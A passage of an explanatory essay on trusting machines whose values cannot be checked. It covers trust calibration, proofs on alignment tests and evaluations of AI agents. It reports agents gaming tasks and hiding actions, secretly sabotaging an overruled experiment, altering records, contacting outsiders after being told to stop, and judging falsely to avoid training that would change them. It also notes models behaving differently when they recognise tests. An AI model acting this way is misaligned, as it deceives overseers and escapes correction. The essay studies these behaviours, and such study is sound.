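# Trust and coordination between people and machines when shared values cannot be checked

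## What does it mean to trust a machine whose values cannot be checked?

A mixed team consists of at least one person and at least one machine whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. Examples include a pilot and an autopilot, or a soldier searching buildings and the drone that scouts them first. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have asked since the 1980s when people trust the machine and when they should.

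A machine with a single job is fairly easy to judge. A pilot can tell whether an altitude hold works by watching the altitude. Judging gets harder when the machine has to choose between conflicting goals. A search robot can be quick or careful, and its design or training determines how much speed it gives up for care. If it learned that trade-off from data, quite possibly nobody can determine what the trade-off is by inspecting the machine, including its makers. The person working with it has priorities too, and most people would struggle to state theirs precisely. Can the two still work together well when no one can confirm that their priorities match? Answering that requires distinguishing a few terms that ordinary speech tends to confuse.

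### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust as the attitude that a partner will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. This attitude is different from reliance, which is the behavior of following the machine's advice or letting it act.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a controller completely and still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes the reverse case, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague without trusting them, because a powerful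 manager would punish the colleague for doing any damage. To an onlooker, this looks the same as trust. A log of how often people accept a machine's advice therefore measures reliance, and is only weak evidence of what they think of the machine.

In management research, Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The part about monitoring and control matters most for machines whose priorities we cannot check, because someone who could check everything would hardly need trust.

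A lot of writing on AI uses the word "trust" without this care. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) criticizes discussions of trust in AI for hardly exploring what the people who must do the trusting mean by it.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a machine and how far the machine deserves it. Trust that exceeds what the machine can do is called overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short can lead to disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

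The word "deserves" in that definition is hard to apply when a machine's values cannot be checked. Lee and See plot trust against the machine's capability, so that well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea to early studies that compared people's reliance on a system with its reliability. They found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, but noted that researchers often link it to the match between perceived and actual performance. That works when performance can be counted, for example as the share of alarms that turn out to be real. It is much less clear what to plot as capability when the question is whether a machine gives up the right amount of safety for speed, because the right amount depends on whose priorities are used to judge it.

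### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier writers on trust had proposed as many as ten qualities that make a partner worth trusting. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the truster believes the partner wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit motive. They define integrity as following principles that the truster finds acceptable.

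Their example is an employee looking for a mentor. A skilled mentor could help but might not. A skilled, honest mentor may still have no particular attachment to the employee, and may use a confession of past mistakes in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor who lacks skill may damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people the wrong things.

Benevolence depends on values. Lee and See describe it as the partner's motives lining up with the truster's. Integrity depends on values in part. Conduct can reveal over time whether a partner sticks to its principles, but a consistent partner may still have unacceptable ones. Mayer and colleagues point out that someone consistently devoted to profit at all costs would lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle. They make the same point about predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news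 is very predictable, and employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves.

That leaves ability, which can be judged almost without reference to values if the machine has only one job. But Lee and See define a machine's performance by how well it achieves the operator's goals. If two of those goals compete, "performs well" has no definite meaning until somebody decides how much of one to give up for the other, and that decision depends on values.

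Lee and See translate the qualities people look for in each other into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it), with purpose replacing benevolence. This is reasonable for an autopilot, since its designers had an intention and can tell the pilots what it was. Purpose is a weaker substitute in a machine that learned its trade-offs from data, because what the machine learned can differ from what its designers intended. This loss matters because trust based on a partner's motives proves less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone, according to research on close relationships that Lee and See cite.

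### Goals, legal principles and values

Members of a team can agree on a goal but disagree badly about what they would sacrifice to reach it. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between goals, principles and values ("Principles command; values recommend; goals direct"), using the example of people and robots who have to defuse a bomb. Defusing the bomb is the goal, a stated end that everyone on the team can recognise as reached or not. A legal principle limits how they may reach it by requiring that no human life be lost. Values concern which outcomes are worth striving for and what may be sacrificed for them. Social values might favour defusing the bomb even if someone dies, provided that saves many others. The team's own values might favour accepting a death as long as the team can continue its mission.

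On their account, a principle is either valid or it isn't, while values come in degrees and trade off against one another. They also hold that values provide guidance where legal principles don't. The bomb case fits that description only loosely, since the social value there permits what the principle forbids. The case makes most sense if nobody can defuse the bomb without someone dying, so that the principle no longer provides useful guidance.

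Hunt and colleagues think that people and machines can align on goals and legal principles, but doubt that they can align on values, which they regard as preferences that people share among themselves and that vary with context. They would leave values to the people involved, and they build a proposal for measuring trust on this view. This is a sensible position on who ought to decide, but it is incomplete as a description of machines. A robot that can either cut the wire now or wait for the street to clear will do one or the other, and either choice amounts to ranking speed against safety. If values are the priorities that settle how competing ends are traded off, then the robot has values, whether or not anyone intended it to.

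### Explicit and implicit values

The difficulty of comparing two sets of values depends on their form. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call values explicit when their holder can write them down as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. Values are implicit when they show only in choices or in answers to questions of preference, such as which of two routes looks better. The distinction applies to machines as well as people. Engineers may be able to show the reward function they wrote for a machine, or the only thing to inspect may be the machine's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation.

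Brown and colleagues count a machine as exactly aligned with a person when its policy is the best possible under the person's reward function, and as approximately aligned when its policy comes within a set margin of the best. The machine's own reward function can differ from the person's, because infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same best choices. This standard is less strict than requiring identical values, and it is more useful for a team, where what matters is how the partner will act.

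In the most general case, which is also the most common outside the laboratory, the person recognises a good trade-off on sight but could not write it down, and the machine is a black box. Brown and colleagues say that this case motivates their work and is challenging, and they leave many of its questions to future research.

### An illustration: armour or speed

A small example with numbers illustrates how the difficulty arises. It adapts the search task that Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) used in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* to study how shared priorities affect trust.

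A soldier has to search a row of buildings as quickly and with as little injury as possible. Before each building, a machine advises whether to take armour inside, and the soldier decides. A soldier who enters without armour loses 10 health points if there is a threat in the building and nothing if there isn't. Armour prevents the injury but slows the search, which always uses up 10 time points. The chance of a threat is p. Someone who places weight w on health places weight 1 − w on time.

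Entering unprotected then has an expected cost of 10 × w × p. Taking armour has a certain cost of 10 × (1 − w). Armour is worth taking when the second figure is smaller than the first, that is, when 1 − w < wp. Rearranged, the condition is

w > 1 / (1 + p).

Suppose the soldier's weight is 0.7 and the machine's is 0.5, and neither figure is visible to the other side.

| Chance of a threat | Weight above which armour pays | Soldier's costs (w = 0.7) | Machine's costs (w = 0.5) | Result |
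|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 | unprotected 2.1, armour 3.0 | unprotected 1.5, armour 5.0 | both favour going in unprotected |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | unprotected 4.9, armour 3.0 | unprotected 3.5, armour 5.0 | soldier favours armour, machine advises against it |

A hundred buildings of the safer sort would produce a hundred agreements. From these the soldier could work out that the machine's weight on health is below 0.77. At the dangerous buildings, though, everything turns on whether it is above or below 0.59, and the hundred agreements leave that open. Agreement at low risk gives the soldier no reason to expect agreement at high risk. (If anything the evidence tilts slightly the other way, since it rules out the most cautious machines and leaves all the reckless ones in play.)

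The soldier wants armour when the chance of a threat is above 0.43. The machine never recommends it, because at equal weights the two costs are equal only when a threat is certain. They therefore disagree in every building where the chance of a threat is between 0.43 and 1. Learning the machine's weight might not have helped the soldier, because "equal weight on health and time" sounds balanced, and it isn't obvious from that description that the machine will never recommend armour.

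Not every difference in values is harmful. A machine with a weight of 0.65 also differs from the soldier, but it would give the soldier's preferred advice at 0.3 and at 0.7, and would give the wrong advice only between 0.43 and 0.54.

The machine in the example is competent. It estimates the threat and does its sums correctly, and the buildings get searched. A reliability score for its threat estimates would be excellent. Yet by the soldier's own measure, following the advice in a dangerous building results in a loss of 4.9, compared with 3.0 for the alternative.

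The soldier can't easily tell from the advice whether the machine has different values or different information, either. If the soldier puts the threat in a building at 0.7 and the machine advises against armour, the machine may put less weight on injury than the soldier does. But a machine with exactly the soldier's weight on injury would give the same advice if its sensors put the threat at 0.4, and it might well be right.

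### Coordination, cooperation and the shared goal

So far the soldier has only had to accept or reject advice, but members of most teams also have to fit their actions together. The US National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of an expert committee's report on teams of people and AI, distinguishes coordination from cooperation. Coordination concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, such as having the armour at the door when the soldier gets there. Cooperation means giving up some individual benefit for the joint goal when the two conflict. A soldier who would much rather wait for armour cooperates by going in without it because another unit needs the street clear by noon.

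According to the committee, the benefits of trust in coordination come mostly from goodwill that builds up between partners, while in cooperation trust directly affects the decision at hand. The committee also describes "strain tests", moments when helping a teammate requires a sacrifice, and notes that passing one is known to strengthen trust. The safer buildings in the armour example involve no strain test, because both sides get what they favour and neither has to give anything up to agree.

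According to the committee, most research on trust in teams, in AI and in automation assumes that the partners share a goal, though it gives no count of studies to support this. It wants the assumption examined, largely for reasons drawn from military work, the setting of its report. In a fast-changing and hostile environment, even people who began with the same goals can come to have different ones as new information arrives and one unit's aims conflict with another's. Protecting civilians can also conflict with completing the mission. An AI system may meet situations unlike those in its training. People may also distrust a system that performs well, because it acts on a wider range of information than they have and so appears to pursue a different goal, as in the smaller case of the soldier puzzled by the 0.4 building.

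The committee uses the word "goals", but the civilian example is about values in the sense used above. The soldier and the machine share the goals of limiting injury and saving time. They disagree about how much risk of injury to accept in order to save a given amount of time. A study that only gave its participants common goals would miss this disagreement.

The committee sees the practical task as working out how partners adapt, negotiate and align their goals as they go. It recommends that researchers look beyond transparency to directability, the ability of one team member to influence what another does and to be influenced in turn. A soldier who can't see the machine's weight might still be able to increase it.

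It is not obvious that the soldier should have that power. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee propose criteria for a machine that responds well to its human partner. One is that the machine should put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the local goals of the person beside it when the two conflict. A machine that met this criterion might keep its weight at 0.5 on purpose, because the commander needs the street cleared quickly. At the door, it would give the same advice as a machine whose weight was 0.5 by accident.

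## Can tests of behaviour show whether values are shared?

The natural way to find out how a machine ranks speed against safety is to test it. Driving examiners watch a learner for half an hour on ordinary roads and infer how that person will drive for decades. Brown and colleagues want a similar "driver's test" for machines, made up of a few questions that a person could give to any agent. They believe they are the first to analyse the problem, and they state exactly what such a test can establish and what the tester has to assume. How well it can work depends on how much behaviour reveals about the priorities behind it, and the theory on this is discouraging.

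### Why conduct leaves values open

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that an observer cannot work back from a policy to a single reward function, because more than one always fits. Some of the alternatives are harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, does not change the machine's choices. But a reward function that gives zero to everything also fits any policy, because it makes every action equally good. It fits a machine that has behaved perfectly for a year, and would still fit if that machine began to behave terribly tomorrow. Brown and colleagues use this case to show that a reward function can be consistent with good conduct without being aligned.

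That argument assumes a machine that is good at getting what its reward function favours. Without this assumption, it is even harder to infer the machine's values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can recover an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational the agent is. Suppose a delivery robot drives over a flower bed every morning. It may plan well and place no weight on flowers, or it may place a lot of weight on flowers and have a bad map. It may also always pick the worst option by its own reward function, in which case it acts exactly like a robot with the opposite reward function that always picks the best. Watching it for more mornings doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since a robot that always picks the worst option is about as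 simple to describe as one that always picks the best.

An engineer who knows that a robot's map is good can rule out a bad map as the cause of its behaviour, but that knowledge doesn't come from watching the robot. People use a lot of such outside knowledge when they judge each other, mostly without noticing. It is unclear how much of it applies to a machine that learned its priorities from data.

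### How close is close enough

Brown and colleagues avoid part of the problem, because their standard of alignment concerns the machine's policy and not its reward function. They call the permitted margin ε. Take some situation s. Let B(s) be the total reward that the best possible policy would collect on average from s onwards, scored by the person's reward function, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Let M(s) be what the machine's policy would collect from the same starting point, with the same scoring. The machine is ε-aligned if

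B(s) − M(s) ≤ ε for every situation s.

Exact alignment means that ε is zero. In the armour example, the machine's advice costs 4.9 and the best choice costs 3.0, a difference of 1.9, so the machine fails for any smaller ε.

This standard is demanding because a machine must meet it in every situation, not just on average. A car that drives perfectly on 999 streets and dangerously on one is not aligned, however rarely anyone visits that street. The standard is also local, because it refers to a particular environment and the situations in it.

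A test is then a set of questions, as small as possible, for which the tester fixes two error rates in advance: the chance that a misaligned machine passes and the chance that an aligned one fails.

### How an answer narrows down the weights

Brown and colleagues build such a test by assuming that the reward for a situation is a weighted sum of its features. A feature might be "this cell is water", and its weight is how good or bad it is. Values can then be written as a list of weights, and a preference between two courses of action as an inequality involving those weights.

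One of their examples is an island drawn as a grid, with a green goal, white land and blue water. The person gives 50 points for reaching the goal and takes off 1 for each white cell and 50 for each blue one. A robot with these weights goes to the goal quickly and avoids the water.

Suppose a simplified test question asks a robot to choose between two routes to a goal, one across three white cells and the other across a single blue cell. A robot that gives weight a to white cells and b to blue ones prefers the white route exactly when 3a > b. On a chart of a against b, the line b = 3a separates two regions, called half-spaces, and the robot's answer shows which one contains its weights. Each further question adds another line. The robots that always answer as the person would are those whose weights lie where the half-spaces matching the person's answers overlap.

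The person's weights pass, since −3 is greater than −50. A robot that takes off 1 for white and only 4 for blue also passes, since −3 is greater than −4. Its penalty for water is much smaller than the person's, but on this island both take the dry route. On another island, where the dry route is five cells long, the robot goes through the water, because −4 is greater than −5, while the person would still walk round. So a robot that is exactly aligned with a person on one island can be badly misaligned with them on another.

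The full construction does this for every situation on the grid. It pairs each action that is best by the person's values with each action that isn't, and each pair gives one inequality:

w · (Φ(best action) − Φ(worse action)) > 0.

Here w lists the machine's weights, and Φ lists the average amount of each feature that follows if the machine takes that action now and then does what the person would want. Brown and colleagues prove that any rational machine whose weights satisfy all of these inequalities is exactly aligned. The inequalities have to be strict because a machine whose weights are all zero makes every left-hand side zero, and so would pass if the condition were "at least zero" instead of "greater than zero".

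A large grid produces many inequalities, but most follow from the others, and a standard technique (linear programming) removes those. On the island, two preference questions are enough to show whether values are shared, provided the robot is rational. The tester checks that the robot would rather move to the goal than visit more white cells, and would rather visit white cells than blue ones.

### Which questions can settle it

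Some testers cannot ask about preferences. Brown and colleagues work out what a tester can establish with different kinds of question. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of situations that can follow from a single action.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | Can it prove exact alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's weights | 1 | yes |
| The reward it assigns to a single situation | at most k | yes |
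| The total future reward it expects | at most k(d + 1) | yes |
| Which of two courses of events it prefers | usually few; two on the island | yes |
| What it does in a situation | no finite number is enough | no |

The last row matters most, because an outsider can observe only a black box's behaviour. If a robot moves at random and one move in four is right, it will still make ten right moves in a row about once in a million tries. A longer run is less likely but still possible, so no number of right moves can prove anything for certain.

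A robot that moves at random is fairly easy to catch in practice, but rare failures are harder to detect. Suppose a machine does the wrong thing once in a thousand times in some situation. A tester who tries that situation a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching the failure, the tester needs about 3,000 tries, which test only that one situation.

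The upper rows of the table offer proof only because Brown and colleagues assume a rational machine, whose answers and conduct both come from a single reward function. The proof about actions applies to any policy, without that assumption. The table therefore does not show that a stated preference is better evidence than an action.

Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing where to test an agent when only its actions can be observed, using randomly generated grids with 50 misaligned agents. Testing wherever a wrong move would have serious consequences took by far the most questions, many of them redundant, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the values stayed equally simple. Testing only in the situations behind the essential inequalities took few questions but let more misaligned agents through. Following the agent along routes chosen to be as informative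 as possible was nearly perfect, though an occasional misaligned agent still passed. Tests based on the agent's weights or preferences made no errors.

### Six questions about driving

Hardly anyone could write down the reward function of a good driver, so Brown and colleagues showed the tester pairs of short drives in a driving simulator, such as two ways of passing another car, and asked which was better. An algorithm used the answers to estimate the weights in the tester's reward function, then built a test from the same pairs. It removed duplicates, pairs whose two drives the tester would rate about equally, and questions whose answers followed from others.

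With simulated testers, the best of these tests classified every candidate correctly. One of those tests had only six questions, drawn from 100 that the simulated tester had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers barely improved accuracy.

The 100% figure depends on how Brown and colleagues defined alignment, though. They counted a candidate reward function as aligned if it agreed with the tester's reward function on all the suitable questions from a pool of more than a thousand. The six-question test therefore perfectly predicted how candidates would do on a much longer test of the same kind. This saves effort, but it is not evidence of how any candidate would drive.

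In a pilot with real human preferences, the best accuracy was 72%. The researchers had looked for a set of candidates in which about half were aligned, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The humans in the pilot were the researchers themselves. They labelled a candidate as aligned or not by generating its best drive and judging whether it looked reasonable. They call this unjustified, because a reward function can produce one sensible drive and still go wrong in situations that a sensible drive never reaches. Some of the 28% counted as the test's errors may therefore be errors in the labels. The pilot met the original problem again, because the researchers needed to know the candidates' values to check the test, and they could only judge those values by watching behaviour.

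### Two questions for every environment

Each of these tests applies to only one environment, and the five-cell detour shows why that is a weakness. Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can establish ε-alignment across an infinite family of environments. The environments must have the same situations and reward function, but actions and their consequences can differ.

A tester can check a machine's whole reward function against a person's, to within a hundredth, by watching its choices in two artificial worlds. The tester first rescales the person's rewards so that the worst situation scores 0 and the best scores 1. In both worlds, the machine can always either stay where it is for ever or take a gamble that leads to the best situation with some probability and otherwise to the worst. If the person scores a situation at 0.60, the gamble there offers a 59% chance of the best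 situation in the first world and a 61% chance in the second. Someone with the person's values would stay in the first world and gamble in the second. A machine that does the same must score the situation between 0.59 and 0.61. The tester sets the odds separately for each situation, so the same two worlds cover all of them.

The margin has to be ε(1 − γ)/2, where ε is the largest shortfall allowed and γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. With γ at 0.99, a margin of 0.01 in each situation guarantees that the machine never falls more than 2 points short, on a scale where the highest possible total is 100.

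Brown and colleagues call the tester in this proof omnipotent, which is fair because the tester must know their own reward function exactly and be able to construct any world. Each "question" also requires the machine's choice in every situation, so with a million situations the two questions require two million answers. For a car, the test would be a world in which every moment of driving offered a lottery between a perfect arrival and the worst possible crash. Nobody could build that world on a road, but the test could be run in a simulator, provided that the machine treated the simulator exactly as it would treat a road.

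### What the guarantees assume

The proofs that allow exact verification assume a rational machine, meaning one that only takes actions that are best by its own reward function. Current AI models don't easily fit that description. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies published by the AI company Anthropic, reports twenty runs of a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked as an assistant on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In 13 runs the model altered company records in a way that could conceal the evidence. In the other seven it didn't, and in some runs it warned people without the founder's knowledge. Under the proofs' definition, a model that does such different things must either be indifferent between them or not be rational. The runs weren't identical, since another AI model played the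 human side and the conversations could differ, so small differences may have changed what the model did. But a test that extrapolates from a few answers to all conduct needs a model that behaves more consistently than this.

Brown and colleagues think their biggest assumption is that the person and the machine share features, meaning that both describe the world in the same terms, even if they weigh those terms differently. They defend it by arguing that features can be as complex as one likes, that some robots can now detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants and ask for new ones, and that an approximate match can still give a useful test. These replies are reasonable when the machine lacks a concept the person has, but they help less when the machine draws a distinction the person never thought of.

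One such distinction is whether a test is going on. Suppose a robot treats "water during a test" and "water at any other time" as separate features. Every question in the test involves only water during a test, so the weight on water at other times doesn't appear in any of the inequalities. That weight could be anything, and the robot would still get full marks. Even the omnipotent tester could not avoid this, because any water in a world built for testing is water during a test.

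The proofs also assume that the machine answers truthfully. A machine that can predict which preferences the person wants to hear could report those and act on others. A tester who observes only actions doesn't rely on the machine's answers, but a machine can fake good conduct too.

### Counting cheats

Much practical testing of AI models in 2026 is cruder than any of this. Testers give a model a multi-step task to carry out as an agent and count how often it does something hardly any user would want. They often look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the automatic check on a task without doing what the task was for. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (July 2026) reports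 that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes results for 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks that offer a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's recent models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run it describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

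Differences of this size are useful to people choosing a machine to work with. Small differences are less useful because the scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

But a low score is only limited evidence about a machine's values. Deleting a colleague's file is wrong by almost anybody's reward function, so the tracker can expose a machine that disregards what everyone wants. It doesn't test how a machine settles trade-offs on which decent people differ. For example, a machine that never cheats might give the soldier's health a great deal of weight or none.

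A score from working alone doesn't necessarily carry over to a team either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the figure reached 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. All the teammates were AI agents, so the experiments don't show what happens when an agent watches a person cut corners. But they do show that a machine's teammates can matter more than the tendency it shows alone, which is all that the tests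 in the theory above examine.

Cheating is hard to count. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on human inspection or another AI model to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted loopholes but omits any others the agent finds.

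### When the machine recognises the test

Some machines can apparently tell a test from real work, at least part of the time, so the worry about a feature that marks out tests is a practical one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra also cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. There is no evidence that it recognised those tests, and Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Still, its score of 0.8% could come from a model that gives great weight to what users want, or from one that does so only when it suspects it is being tested.

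Evidence that a model recognises a possible test doesn't prove that this changes its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues looked for a link in a scenario where an agent could secretly interfere with an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be a test, far more often than most other models. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Sabotage was slightly more common when the model mentioned a possible test, the opposite of what would be expected, but the difference is too small to mean much.

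Firmer evidence comes from an experiment reported by Lynch and colleagues. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its rate of blackmail in an older test scenario rose from zero to about 7%. At least part of its perfect score therefore depended on recognising the scenario as a test. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, so its silence doesn't show that it was unaware of being tested.

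An agent can also mistake reality for a test. In August 2026 Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described an incident in which British testers had given models access to the internet. The testers did not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario. An agent that takes reality for a test may do things that it would otherwise avoid. Its conduct then makes its values look worse than they are, though this hardly reassures the person relying on it.

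### Priorities that nobody assigned

Lynch and colleagues set out to find serious misconduct, not to measure how common it is. They wrote simulated jobs in which a failure would do harm, ran leading models through them, and read the transcripts. In several cases the agents acted on priorities that nobody had given them.

In the sabotage scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment because it would take away a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader had overruled the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid the interference so that the experiment appeared to have succeeded. The other eleven models hid an intervention in one of 220 runs. Open interference was much more common. Depending on the model, the agent blocked or changed the work and told the team it had done so in between a tenth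 and two thirds of runs.

In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found that a safety result its company was about to publish looked misleading. It told its superiors, who told it to drop the issue. It then tried and failed to contact outsiders directly, and gave a hesitant employee first evidence and then wording so that she could raise the matter outside the company. Agents rarely sent confidential information out themselves, and no model did so in more than 3 runs in 20.

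Many people would sympathise with these priorities, which included honesty about safety and protection for beings that might be harmed. But alignment is always with a particular person, and an agent can fail the laboratory that employs it because it shares the values of a concerned member of the public.

The rates are weak evidence of which model is safest. Lynch and colleagues refined their scenarios against particular models until something went wrong, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a scenario in which it would misbehave. A single run in which an agent understands an instruction and secretly works against it is still strong evidence that values are not shared, though even a hundred good runs can't prove that they are.

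Even strong evidence falls short of proof because, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, the agent might have different values or might have made a mistake. In one experiment, Lynch and colleagues found a good way to tell these apart. They had AI models judge transcripts in which another model had refused an order, either to help with experiments designed to distress AI systems or to maintain a surveillance system. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers then varied what they said would happen to the answer.

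Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4% of cases when a "no" would be used to train future models out of such refusals, but in 3.3% when a "yes" would be used that way. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both conditions. A judge that simply misread the transcripts would have been wrong about equally often in both, so the pattern points to a preference about the outcome.

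This goes further than watching, because the experimenters changed only what was at stake. It lets a tester learn something about a machine's values even without a full theory of how rational the machine is. The method is limited because the experimenters had to guess in advance which outcome the model might care about. They chose transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, but they might have done so more often if the transcripts had covered different subjects.

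The experiment also bears on whether models answer truthfully. The models changed their answers because of what the tester planned to do with them, and anyone testing values also plans to do something with the answers. Giving the judges a stricter definition of "followed instructions" sharply reduced errors, to 6.7% for Mythos Preview, though mostly because that model then declined to answer in the required form.

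AI models also do much of the testing. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage and fraud scenarios, one AI model conducted the conversations and a GPT-5.5 judge produced the rates. The researchers also had models that conducted the conversations write a verdict at the end of their own audits, and told them that a "no" would lead to training that removed refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong verdict in all ten of its audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the researchers reversed the consequence, none of the 30 verdicts was wrong.

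## Can looking inside the machine, or asking it, settle the matter?

Tests of conduct fall short because different priorities can produce the same behaviour. Looking inside the machine might show which priorities it has. In Brown and colleagues' theory, a tester who can read a machine's reward weights needs only one question to prove exact alignment. If the machine in the armour example stored such weights, the soldier could look up how it weighs health against time.

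Engineers write lists like that for some robots, but a language model has no such list. Its developer can read all of the billions of numbers in it, but none of them is labelled "health" or "time". Researchers can still get partial information about its values by examining its internal workings, reading the reasoning it writes down, or asking it to describe itself.

### Reading the activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Researchers can use labelled examples to fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the labels from the activations. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes probes for the ten basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security and achievement. On two open models, the probes' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the correct scores, where 1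 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *BACH-V* (2026) adds evidence that activation patterns for values affect what a model does. When the researchers amplified the pattern for a value, the model judged more situations to be relevant to that value, and its decisions also shifted.

So a model can represent security as a distinct concept, and the concept can influence its choices. But the soldier needs to know how much time the machine would give up for security, and a probe might give a high score just because the conversation is about locks. Inferring a priority from the score requires assuming that a stronger pattern means a greater weight in decisions. It also requires assuming that ten categories from research on people fit the way a machine divides up the world, which is the same assumption of shared features that Brown and colleagues make.

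Probes can find only what researchers thought to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that needs no such labels. One copy of a model turns an activation into a passage of ordinary text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards text that allows a close reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) score the result as

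1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

The score is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable mainly by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text.

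Some of the text does correspond to something in the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model's rhyme changed to match. Other parts of the text were false, such as a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the couplet.

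An invented claim about the model's priorities is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check by rereading the input. This is because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly to check the text against them. They check indirectly, for example by changing the input and seeing whether the text changes as expected. Such checks give some support to the text's broad themes, but they are far too weak to establish that a machine's weight on health is 0.5 and not 0.7.

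### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading these steps gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They also warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last.

The machine's written reasoning could help the soldier tell a difference in values from a difference in information. If the machine advises against armour and its reasoning includes its estimate of the threat, the soldier can see whether they simply disagree about the threat.

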